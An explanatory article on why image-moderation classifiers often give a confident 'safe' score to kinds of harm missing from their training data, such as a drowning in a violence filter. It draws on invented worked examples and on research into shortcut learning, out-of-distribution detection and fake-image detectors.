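# Can image classifiers recognise categories missing from their training data? The limits of content-moderation filters

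## What an image filter decides, and what it means for a category to be unseen

Online services run image-moderation filters on uploaded pictures to find those that break the law or the service's own rules. Most filters are classifiers. A developer collects example images, people label each one as harmless or as showing some kind of harm, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs agree with the labels. The network then scores unlabelled pictures, and its accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on. Training data are unrepresentative when their mix of content differs from that of the pictures the filter is used on. In the extreme case, they lack whole categories.

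Suppose a developer trains a violence filter on photographs of street fights, shootings and open wounds. A user later uploads a photograph of a man holding another man's head under water. The picture shows no weapon or blood, and the training set contained nothing like it. A human moderator would remove it. Whether the filter flags it depends on what the network computes from the picture and what the service does with the result.

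### From picture to action

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. Successive layers turn this grid into a list of features, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers, each of which rises or falls with some visual pattern in the image. The network learns these patterns in training, without anyone picking them by hand, because they help it reproduce the labels. Many have no everyday name, but in a violence filter one feature might rise with wet red texture and another with the outline of a gun.

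The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a number called the logit. A large positive logit counts as evidence of harm and a large negative one as evidence against it. A fixed formula converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95 and −3 becomes about 0.05. A filter for several harms produces one score for each. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers in general as a feature extractor with a classification layer on top.

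Commercial services return their results in much this form. OpenAI's moderation model gives each harm category a score from 0 to 1 and the whole image a yes-or-no result. In its worked example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the scores as calibrated, meaning they should reflect how likely the content is to match the category.

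A filter blocks an image or sends it to review only if the image's score is above a set threshold. By default, Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50 percent, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference page, but customers can set another figure. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, graphic violence, and a second system that deletes the post, demotes it or passes it to human reviewers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced systems in which staff still make the most complex decisions. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals and not as automatic blocks. The war-film frame, for example, does show violence, but a site for film lovers may still want to keep it.

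### Errors and how to count them

A filter produces a false negative when it passes a harmful image as safe, and a false positive when it flags a harmless one. In a well-known false positive, Facebook removed a photograph of the sixteenth-century statue of Neptune in Bologna as sexually explicit. *Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2019), a study by Cambridge Consultants for the British communications regulator Ofcom, recounts the case.

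If a service lowers its threshold, the score at which it acts, it misses less harm but removes more innocent pictures; raising the threshold has the opposite effect. The choice depends on the audience. Cambridge Consultants contrast a children's website, which must catch almost all nudity, with an adult site that cares much less. Platforms also change their thresholds over time. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Other things being equal, such a change means fewer wrongful removals and more false negatives.

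Recall is the share of harmful images that a filter flags. Subgroup recall is that share for one kind of harm, and it can differ widely from overall recall. The figures below are invented examples for the violence filter described above.

| Kind of violent image | Uploaded | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights, shootings, open wounds | 950 | 900 | 94.7% |
| Person held under water | 50 | 5 | 10.0% |
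| All violent images | 1,000 | 905 | 90.5% |

An overall recall of about 90 percent looks good, and it would be higher if drownings made up a smaller share of the test images, because the missed drownings would lower the total less. If the test set contains no drownings, the developer measures 94.7 percent and has no way of learning the filter's recall for drownings.

Lowering the threshold may or may not help with those 45 missed pictures. If they scored 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 would catch them. If they scored 0.02, any threshold low enough to catch them would probably also flag a great many holiday photographs. Human review has the same limitation, because services commonly use the score to choose what people look at. In the workflow that Cambridge Consultants describe, automated systems remove content they classify as harmful above a set level of certainty, and moderators receive the content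 that the systems could not classify with high certainty. A drowning that scores 0.02 is a silent false negative, meaning a harmful image passed as safe with no sign of doubt that would send it to a person. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* also mention sending human reviewers a random sample of predictions, which can include such a picture whatever its score.

### Three situations called "unseen"

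Strictly, an unseen category is a kind of image with no labelled examples in the data used to train the classifier for its task. People also use "unseen" more loosely, and it can cover three situations that call for different remedies.

One way a category can be unseen is that the model has no output for it. OpenAI's moderation model has thirteen categories, and seven of them work on text only, among them hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. When a developer sends an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 for all seven. A zero for hate then means that the model did not assess the image for hate, but it looks the same as a very confident "no". Developers can tell the difference by checking another field in the response, which lists the types of input that each score covers. For suspected images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI tells developers not to use this model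 at all and offers approved organisations a separate classifier. Rekognition also has a fixed list, so it cannot return a label for a harm outside that list. AWS's *Content moderation* page names explicit or suggestive content, violence, drugs, tobacco, alcohol, hate symbols, gambling and disturbing content.

The drowning photograph is a different problem because the filter has an output for violence, which the picture shows, but its training images left out this kind of violence. A customer can rarely check for such gaps. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which includes a drowning. The document describes the training data in general terms, as a mixture of public, production and synthetic material. It does not break down the violent images by kind, and its accuracy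 table covers only text.

In the remaining situation, a known harm appears in an unfamiliar style or setting, such as a stabbing drawn as a cartoon or a street fight filmed through a night-vision camera. The training data contained stabbings and fights, so only their appearance is new.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mismatch between the images used to train a classifier and those it is later used on. In a covariate shift, the images look different but the correct label for any given image stays the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) writes this as P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x), where x is the image and y its label. Li and colleagues give the example of a change from photographs to cartoon versions. In a semantic shift, the new images include categories that were absent from the training data, so P_train(y) = 0 for each new label.

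*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes and points out that common benchmarks mix them. Unlike *ImageNet-OOD*, it formally defines semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed. This definition is hard to apply to moderation, where a new kind of harm also brings pictures that look new. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise observes that a shift in the labels naturally triggers a shift in the images. The zero-probability definition is easier to work with.

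On that definition, the unfamiliar style is a covariate shift, and a harm for which the model has no output is a semantic shift. The new subtype could be either, depending on how specific the labels are. If the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless", the drowning photograph has a label that was common in training, and strictly speaking only the appearance of the harmful images has changed. If each kind of violence has its own label, "drowning" had a probability of zero in training, so the shift is semantic. The more specific labels suit moderation better, because a platform needs to know which kinds of harm its filter can recognise.

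A filter with coarse labels can classify an unseen category correctly, unlike the classifiers in the standard research examples. Li and colleagues say that under semantic shift a model "has no hope of reaching a correct label", and their example is a classifier for cats and dogs that receives an aeroplane, for which neither label is correct. The violence filter also has only two labels, but one of them, "harmful", is correct for the drowning. The filter can reach that label even though no training image showed a drowning, provided that the features it computes push the logit far enough.

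New subtypes matter most for moderation. Anyone who reads the documentation can see that an output is missing, and a service can fill the gap with another tool. Developers can often anticipate changes of style by redrawing, darkening or blurring harmful images already in the collection and testing the filter on the results. They can't do this for a new subtype because they have no examples to alter, and the name of the category suggests that the filter covers it. New subtypes also keep appearing. Cambridge Consultants observe that most systems learn from an initial dataset and then make decisions on new content, so developers have to retrain them as harmful material evolves. Developers can't retrain a filter on new material until somebody notices and labels it.

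### Why there is no "unknown"

A filter that computes a single harm score can only pass or block an image, and a low score covers two very different cases. The network may have detected good evidence of a harmless scene, such as a birthday cake with candles, or it may have detected hardly anything that it was trained to associate with violence. In both cases the score falls below the threshold and the image goes up on the site. With its default setting, Rekognition would return no label for either image.

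Classifiers generally have no output for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues describe a network trained only to separate cars from trucks, which may confidently label a dog as a truck if the features that separate the vehicles happen to match some of the dog's features. Which label the dog gets hardly matters, but in moderation an unfamiliar harmful image tends to be published, because the service publishes by default and acts only on evidence of harm. A service could instead publish only what a filter recognises as safe, but it would then hold back every harmless picture of an unusual kind, which few large platforms could tolerate.

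The 2021 survey argues that a model should make no prediction when an image belongs to a new class. A service that handles uploads cannot fully follow this advice, because it must either show the image or not. The closest it can come is to hold the image for human review, which requires some sign that the image is unfamiliar. Novelty detectors, which ordinary two-way filters lack, try to provide this sign by flagging inputs unlike the training data. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition.

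### Copies, new files and new kinds

Classifiers usually work alongside hash matching, an older and simpler tool. Ofcom explains that hash matching converts known harmful images into digital fingerprints, or hashes, and stores them in a database. When somebody tries to upload the same image or a similar version, the fingerprints match, and the service can block the file without anyone having to look at it. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* points out that this matters a good deal for images of child abuse.

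Services can tune how similar a version must be to count as a match. Meta gives the example of a misleading health post and a screenshot of the same post with a computer's menu bar across the top. A matching system that is too strict treats the screenshot as a new image and lets it through. One that is too loose also removes a third, nearly identical picture in which two changed words have made the headline true. At any setting, hash matching finds only copies and near-copies of files that somebody has already identified. When an attack is first broadcast live, as the 2019 shootings at two mosques in Christchurch were, there is no stored file to match it against. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* describes a similar difficulty with image generators, which can produce endless variants that match no stored fingerprint.

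A trained classifier scores patterns and needs no earlier copy of an image, so it can flag a photograph taken a minute ago. British regulation now relies on this difference between classifiers and hash matching. Under measures that Ofcom announced in November 2026, more services will have to use hash matching to find known child abuse images, and some will also have to run automated tools that look for unknown ones. Those required to look for unknown images include all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms, according to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom expects the duties to take effect from early 2027, if Parliament approves them.

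In these rules, an "unknown" image is one whose fingerprint is not in any database. It may still belong to a category that the classifier's training data covered thoroughly, in which case a high score is unsurprising. The drowning photograph is not in any database, and its category is also missing from the training data. A classifier can in principle still catch it, but only through features it learned from other kinds of violence.

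A vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together, can judge a picture against a written description. A service can therefore add "holding a person under water" to its policy without collecting labelled examples, and the model can in principle apply the new wording immediately. But a filter built on such a model may still limit customers to fixed categories. OpenAI built its moderation model on GPT-4o, a general model that accepts both text and images, yet the moderation service returns scores for thirteen fixed categories.

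## How features missing from training turn into a confident "safe" verdict

A violence filter can score a photograph of a drowning close to zero even if its code and labels have no errors. If training never required the filter to learn a feature that a drowning would activate, the logit stays low and the filter returns a confident "safe".

### What training has a reason to learn

Training starts from random weights or from a network already trained on other pictures. It measures the error on each labelled example and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average error. For a filter that outputs a probability of harm p, the usual error measure is the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful picture adds about 0.05 to the total loss if the filter gives it a score of 0.95, and about 3 if the score is 0.05.

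Only the training examples enter that average. A feature that rises when hands press a head below a waterline would identify most drownings, but if the training set contains no drownings, the feature stays near zero for harmful and harmless examples alike. Giving it a large weight would not reduce the average error, so training does not push the network to build the feature, or to use it if the network already computes it.

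A filter can also fail to learn patterns that do appear in its training examples. If every fight in the training set shows blood, the filter can reach a low error by detecting blood. Learning what a struggle between two people looks like would then barely reduce the error further, even though that pattern would also appear in a drowning.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random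 guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position alone.

Shape was the intended rule, but position worked equally well on the training images, and so did counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set could not reveal that the network had learned the wrong rule, because developers usually make one by setting aside a random part of the same collection, which contains the same coincidence. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a common design for image work, could not have taken this shortcut, but realistic image classifiers take others. One system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise hospital systems, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

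When several patterns fit the labels, networks tend to use the simplest, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* with pictures made of two halves. Pictures in one class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and those in the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the digits were much easier to tell apart. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 such pictures all reached 100 percent accuracy.

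They then replaced one half at a time with a half drawn at random. Random digits completely scrambled the networks' scores, while random vehicles left them essentially unchanged. The networks had not used the vehicles, although one of the four designs reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. In a related test on artificial data, networks used one simple feature and none of the 249 complex ones. In another, they used a simple feature that was right about 95 percent of the time instead of complex features that were always right.

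Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to bring out the effect, and real photographs rarely offer such a clear choice between simple and complex features, but there is some evidence from more natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that models trained on two real image collections depended on only a small part of the variation in their inputs. However, *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks do not entirely ignore complex features when the simple ones predict the label only for certain subgroups.

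More data can also change what a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the improvement in fit justifies the added complexity. This suggests that the content of a moderation team's new examples matters as well as their number. Another 100,000 images of bloody fights would leave the blood shortcut as accurate as before. Images of bloodless fights would make the shortcut fail during training, so learning to recognise struggles would improve the network's fit.

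### Why reweighting cannot supply a missing category

A developer who knows that the training mix is wrong can give some examples more weight than others. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies the error on each training example by p_use/p_train, which is how common such images are in use divided by how common they are in training. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls this method principled and widely adopted, and explains that it reduces the problem of a changed mix to estimating that ratio.

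Suppose that drownings make up 5 percent of violent uploads but only 0.5 percent of the violent training images. Each training example of a drowning then gets a weight of 10, compared with 1 for a kind of violence whose share is the same in both, so training penalises the filter much more for missing it. If the training set contains no drownings, the ratio is 5 percent divided by zero, which is undefined, and there is no example to apply a weight to.

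The algebra behind the method has the same gap. The developer wants a low average error on the images in use, and rewrites that average in terms of the training images:

Σ p_use(x) · loss(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] · loss(x)

The two sides are equal only if p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_use(x) is. Images that occur in use but never in training contribute only to the left side. If the training set has no images of drowning, a filter could therefore bring its weighted training error to zero and still miss every drowning. Showing the network some examples more often doesn't help either, because there are no drowning images to repeat.

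*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) states the condition formally: any input with a probability above zero under the distribution in the numerator must also have a probability above zero under the one in the denominator. It adds that such weights tend to be large and variable, so training needs more examples. Reweighting is therefore unreliable even for very rare categories. A filter that counts ten drowning photographs ten times each may learn to recognise the swimming pool in them rather than the drowning.

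Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extended importance weighting to cases where the training data cover only part of what a model encounters in use. Their procedure divides a set of validation data into images that resemble the training data and images that fall outside it. It applies weights to the covered part and trains directly on the outside images, so it still needs examples of what the training data lack.

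Reweighting is limited for this reason, but a filter won't necessarily miss every image from a category absent from its training data. An image of a drowning may still activate features that the filter learned from images of fights.

### How the score comes out low

With features z, weights w and a constant b called the bias, the logit s and the probability of harm p are:

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

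p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

An invented violence filter has three features and a bias of −4. The first feature detects open wounds, with a weight of 3. The second detects the outline of a weapon, with a weight of 2.5. The third detects two bodies gripping each other, with a weight of 1.5. A photograph of a knife attack, a familiar kind of harm, activates all three features at 1. The drowning photograph activates only the third, and only at 0.4, because the water hides most of one body. A picture of an empty street activates none.

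| Image | Wounds | Weapon | Grip | Logit s | Probability of harm | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Drowning | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −3.4 | 0.032 | 0.968 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The filter gives the drowning a 0.968 probability of being safe, a false negative that triggers no warning. It is less confident in its correct verdict on the knife attack, which it gives a 0.953 probability of being harmful.

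An image of two people hugging at a railway station activates the grip feature at 1, which gives a logit of −2.5 and a probability of 0.076. The hug scores higher than the drowning, so any threshold low enough to flag the drowning also flags the hug.

The bias accounts for most of this result, and training makes it negative because that reduces the loss on harmless pictures. Many of these show no wounds, weapons or struggles, so their logit is b. With a bias of 0, each would get a score of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69. With a bias of −4, the loss falls to 0.018. The knife attack still has a loss of only 0.049, because its features add 7 to the logit, so −4 works very well on the training examples. The drowning would have had a loss of 3.43, about seventy times that of the knife attack, and training would have adjusted the weights to reduce it. But the training set contained no drownings, so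 this loss was never calculated.

Calibration, which OpenAI claims for its moderation scores, does not remove the problem. Developers check calibration as an average over a set of test images. If the set contains no drownings, a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on it and still give every image of a drowning a score of 0.03 once deployed.

A real filter also has features with negative weights, which count as evidence that a picture is harmless. Suppose the invented filter has a fourth feature, for swimming pools, with a weight of −2 because the training set included many holiday photographs. The missing evidence of harm already leaves the drowning picture with a low logit of −3.4. If the drowning takes place in a pool, the logit falls to −5.4 and the probability of harm to 0.0045.

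*Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) measured both effects in detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors resemble harm filters in form because they compute one logit, and a high value means "fake". Rajan and Lee took an existing detector trained on the output of one image generator, Latent Diffusion. They passed 3,000 real photographs through the part of Latent Diffusion that compresses and rebuilds pictures, and separately through the corresponding part of a newer generator, FLUX. The two sets of rebuilt pictures had the same content and differed only in how well the generators had reproduced it. For each picture, Rajan and Lee added up the contributions of the positive-weight and negative-weight features separately.

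The FLUX pictures produced much less evidence of fakery than the Latent Diffusion pictures. They also often produced more evidence of being real, probably because Latent Diffusion, the older generator, reproduced fine detail badly and the detector had learned to treat fine detail as a sign of a genuine photograph. Rajan and Lee then retrained the detector's last layer with a rule that forbade negative weights. Its average precision on FLUX images, which measures how well it ranks fakes above real pictures, rose from 57.25 to 99.33 out of 100.

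Here, the detector's features contained usable evidence that the images were fake, but the evidence for "real" outweighed it. The same repair is unlikely to work for every unseen harm. FLUX and Latent Diffusion belong to the same broad family of generators and leave related traces, while a drowning may share very little with a knife attack.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The worked example assumes that an unseen category activates few of the features a classifier has learned. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, collected evidence that this usually happens. They wanted to explain why the logits of ordinary object classifiers are fairly good at revealing pictures of unknown objects, although nobody trains the classifiers to do this. They hypothesise that the logits work mainly because familiar features are absent, and that detecting new features contributes little.

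Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and then showed it pictures from all ten. They counted a feature in the network's last feature layer as active if its value exceeded 1. Pictures from the six known categories had about 10 active features on average, and pictures from the four novel categories had about 6. The novel pictures also had fewer active features at every other cut-off except the very lowest.

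A lower count doesn't show which features are missing. The missing ones might respond to backgrounds, such as sky or grass, rather than to the objects. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, an image collection in which people have outlined each object. They chose eight categories as known, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and held out seven as novel, including cars, cats and sofas. Because the collection is small, they added matching pictures from the much larger ImageNet to the training set.

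They then copied each picture and strongly blurred the object in the copy, leaving the background alone. A feature whose value fell after the blurring had been responding to the object's presence, and one whose value rose had been responding to its absence. Features that barely changed depended on the background, or perhaps on the object's outline, which the blurring did not remove. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight in a given category's logit, so the features that depend on the object fall into four groups.

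The researchers used these groups to work out where a novel picture lost score. They compared each feature's contribution to the picture's highest logit with that feature's average contribution for known pictures of the same category. The table gives the result for image 838, which had the lowest maximum logit of the 857 novel images.

| Feature responds to | Weight | Contribution to the fall in the logit |
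|---|---|---|
| Presence of the object | Positive | 6.232 |
| Absence of the object | Negative | 1.114 |
| Absence of the object | Positive | 0.050 |
| Presence of the object | Negative | 0.130 |

The four figures add up to about 7.5, and 83 percent of this loss came from the first group, the features that normally rise when a known object is in view and support its category. Image 838 activated them weakly. Features that would have counted against the category because they responded to a wrong object contributed only 0.130.

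Image 838 shows the effect at its strongest in the collection. Across all 857 novel images, the first group still explained nearly all of the variation in how novel a picture appeared. But the effect reversed for images at the other end of the ranking, which activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known picture did, even though they showed cars, cats or other objects that the network had never learned. The overall separation between known and novel pictures was modest, with an AUC of 0.67. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel picture looks more novel than a randomly chosen known one, and guessing would give 0.5.

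The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object should make it look novel, since this removes familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer tested how well novel pictures could be told apart from blurred pictures of known objects, the AUC fell to 0.54, close to guessing. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), by another group, tested a handwritten-digit model on characters from other writing systems and on images of noise. The characters share more familiar structure with digits than the noise does, and they were harder to recognise as foreign, as the hypothesis predicts.

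*A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) presents an earlier experiment, which suggests that training fails to create some of the missing features and that the network also computes useful information that its last layer does not use. The researchers again trained a network on six CIFAR-10 categories and held out four. The highest logit separated known from novel pictures with an AUC of 0.776. A second classifier, given the network's features and labelled examples of the novel categories, reached 0.905. When the researchers trained the original network on all ten categories, the figure rose to 0.987.

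The step from 0.776 to 0.905 measures information that was in the features but that the highest logit did not use. The further step to 0.987 measures information that the network had not captured because its training lacked four categories. With 80 known and 20 novel categories from the CIFAR-100 collection, the three figures were 0.717, 0.789 and 0.809. The second classifier had labelled examples of the novel categories, which nobody has for a truly unseen category. Dietterich also warned that simple linear models cannot easily extract the hidden information, and a filter's last layer is such a model.

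*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the last layer wastes information. Training gives small weights to features that do not help to tell the known categories apart, and those weights also suppress signals that could reveal an unknown one. The violence filter might have a feature for submerged faces from earlier training on general pictures, but with a weight of 0.01, that feature would add almost nothing to the score.

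Dietterich and Guyer compare such networks to the kittens in an experiment Blakemore and Cooper published in 1970. The kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines, and afterwards they were virtually blind to contours at right angles to those lines. The analogy illustrates the claim that a system that learns from limited variation may be unable to register any other kind.

### Why a harm filter loses the warning

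Dietterich and Guyer studied object classifiers, not moderation. Applying their result to harm filters is an inference, and it leads to a more worrying conclusion than theirs.

The classifiers have one logit for each known category. Every training picture belonged to one of these categories, and training raised the logit for the correct one. If all the logits are low for a picture, it differs from almost everything in the training set. Low logits are therefore a useful warning, and many novelty detectors rely on them.

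A filter with a single harm logit learns from a different mixture of pictures than an object classifier does. Much of its training set is harmless pictures, and training pushes their logits down. A low logit is therefore the normal result for breakfasts, sunsets and family portraits. Low logits would have marked a picture of a drowning as unfamiliar in an object classifier, but in this filter they make it look ordinary.

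Adding more harm categories to a filter does not make low scores in every category a warning sign. Such scores would be suspicious in an object classifier, because every picture in its training data belonged to some category. But a filter with separate scores for violence, nudity, drugs and gambling is expected to score a harmless picture low on all four.

Researchers have measured a similar problem in detectors of AI-generated images. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested a network trained on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, which belongs to a family of generators known as GANs. The detector caught about 60 percent of the fakes from two other GANs. It caught only 3.05, 4.67 and 4.9 percent of the fakes from three generators of different types, while still classifying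 more than 99 percent of the real photographs correctly.

The training data contained equal numbers of real and fake pictures, so a shortage of fakes cannot explain the result. When Ojha and colleagues examined the network's feature space, they found the ProGAN fakes in one tight cluster and the real photographs in a second, looser one, together with fakes from a newer type of generator. They concluded that the network had learned to detect the traces that GANs leave but had learned very little about what real photographs have in common. They call "real" a "sink class", which receives anything without those traces.

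Detecting fake images is similar in structure to moderation, with "fake" corresponding to "harmful" and a new type of generator to a new kind of harm. The content is less similar, because fakes differ from photographs in faint pixel patterns that may vary between generators, whereas many kinds of violence share visible features such as injuries or frightened faces. The recall of 3 to 5 percent is therefore not an estimate of recall for violence filters.

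Later studies of fake detection describe the same imbalance. *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024) reports that detectors quickly fit the fakes in their training set and learn features that vary in only a few directions, which limits their ability to represent anything new. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) adds that detectors pick up accidental differences in subject matter between the real and fake training pictures. According to *DailyBench* (2026), existing detectors are still substantially less accurate on fakes than on real pictures.

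Even an object classifier can fail to warn of an unfamiliar object when something familiar appears beside it. Dietterich and Guyer point out that the familiar object activates its usual features, so the highest logit stays high and the novel object goes unnoticed. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) similarly describes how systems for spotting abnormal images consistently miss abnormalities made up of truly new features if they rely on familiar features alone. Harmful pictures often have ordinary surroundings. A picture of a drowning may also show many things that a classifier of everyday scenes would recognise, such as deckchairs, parasols and other swimmers.

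### When the score behaves differently

The invented filter gave a confident "safe" because its bias was −4, which was that low because the harmless training pictures had no features of their own. Some filters also learn positive evidence that a picture is harmless, and these can behave differently.

A model with one logit for "harmful" and another for "safe" computes the probability of harm as e^(s_harm) / (e^(s_harm) + e^(s_safe)), so only the difference between the two logits matters. Suppose both biases are 0, and typical harmless pictures reach a "safe" logit of 4 because they activate features for things like food, landscapes and smiling faces. A photograph of a drowning with a dark, unfamiliar background might activate none of these features. Its "safe" logit would then be 0 and its "harmful" logit 0.6, from the weak grip feature. This gives a probability of harm of 0.65, so a threshold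 of 0.5 would catch the picture. If the same drowning took place on a sunny beach that activated the usual "safe" features, the probability would fall back to 0.032.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that many networks do fall back on their biases. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data to varying degrees, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to approach a constant close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the mix of labels in its training set.

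The mechanism fits Dietterich and Guyer's observation of fewer active features. Unfamiliar inputs matched the learned weights poorly, and their signal shrank as it passed through the later layers. The remaining output came mostly from the biases, which training had set close to the average answer.

A harm filter's score for a very unfamiliar picture should drift towards the proportion of harmful pictures in its training data. If half were harmful, the score should approach 0.5, which many services would treat as doubtful. If 2 percent were harmful, it should approach 0.02, and the service would publish the picture. A developer who trains on a realistic stream of uploads, most of them harmless, therefore gets a filter that defaults to "safe" for very unfamiliar pictures.

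The balanced detector that Ojha and colleagues tested classified nearly all the unfamiliar fakes as real, but this does not necessarily contradict the pattern that Kang and colleagues describe. The accuracy figures record only which side of the threshold each picture fell on, so they do not show how confident the detector was. A score of 0.45 counts as "real" just as a score of 0.01 does. The pattern is also a tendency across whole datasets. It failed in some cases, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say they do not yet know exactly when to expect it.

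Some features respond to the absence of a pattern. A network can build one by starting from a large positive constant and subtracting the pattern's strength, so the feature stays high until the pattern appears. A violence filter, for example, might contain a feature that rises when a picture lacks any calm, upright human figure. If that feature has a positive weight, a picture of a drowning could raise the score because no such figure is present. Features of this kind hardly mattered in image 838, but Rajan and Lee suspected them of causing trouble in another test. When they forbade negative weights in the last layer while training a whole network, it became less accurate on real photographs. They suggest the network had learned to treat the absence of "real" features as evidence of fakery, so those features still affected its verdict despite the ban on negative weights.

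Unfamiliar pictures can also produce false alarms. A child at a costume party with red paint on his face and a toy gun in his hand would activate the invented filter's wound and weapon features at 1, even if the training set contained no costume parties. The logit would be 1.5 and the probability of harm 0.82. Real networks produce such matches too, since some novel PASCAL images activated familiar features more strongly than known objects did. Gaps in the harmless training pictures therefore lead to wrongful removals, which users can notice and appeal. If the filter misses a drowning, the uploader won't appeal, and the service may never learn of the error unless a viewer reports the picture.

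## When an unseen category is recognised all the same

A violence filter can flag a kind of violence that its training set lacked if the picture activates enough of the features that the filter already counts towards harm. The invented filter described above gives a weight of 3 to open wounds, 2.5 to the outline of a weapon and 1.5 to two bodies gripping each other, with a bias of −4. Suppose its training set contained no animal attacks, and a user uploads a photograph of a large dog mauling a man. The wounds are visible, and the grip feature responds to the dog as it would to a second person. The wound and grip features both reach 1, so the logit is −4 + 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the probability of harm is 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the picture.

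For a threshold t, the filter flags a picture when

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ > ln(t / (1 − t)) − b

At t = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the features must together add more than 4. No single feature can do that.

| Features fully active | Sum | Logit | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounds only | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Weapon and grip | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Wounds and grip | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
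| Wounds and weapon | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The dog attack picture scores only just above the threshold. If dusk weakened the wound feature from 1 to 0.8, the probability would drop to 0.475 and the filter would let the picture through. Recall on an unseen category can therefore be uneven. The filter may catch attacks with bright, visible wounds and miss the rest, so catching one picture is little evidence that it will catch the next.

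Real detectors show a similar unevenness. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several single-purpose detectors on harms they were not built to detect. One violence detector had an accuracy of 0.843 on violent pictures, 0.427 on weapons, 0.389 on gunmen, 0.088 on hangings and 0.000 on cigarettes. NudeNet, a nudity detector, scored 0.438 on sexual content and 0.000 on all five other sets. Weapons often appear in violent scenes and cigarettes seldom do, so the pattern fits the idea of shared features. The evidence is weak, though, because the violence detector may have been trained on pictures that included guns, and a nudity detector has no output for a cigarette.

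### Training on some subtypes and testing on others

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, removed this uncertainty by controlling which subtypes a network saw in training. They grouped the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader classes, then randomly split each class's subtypes between training and testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. The drowning photograph poses the same kind of problem for the violence filter.

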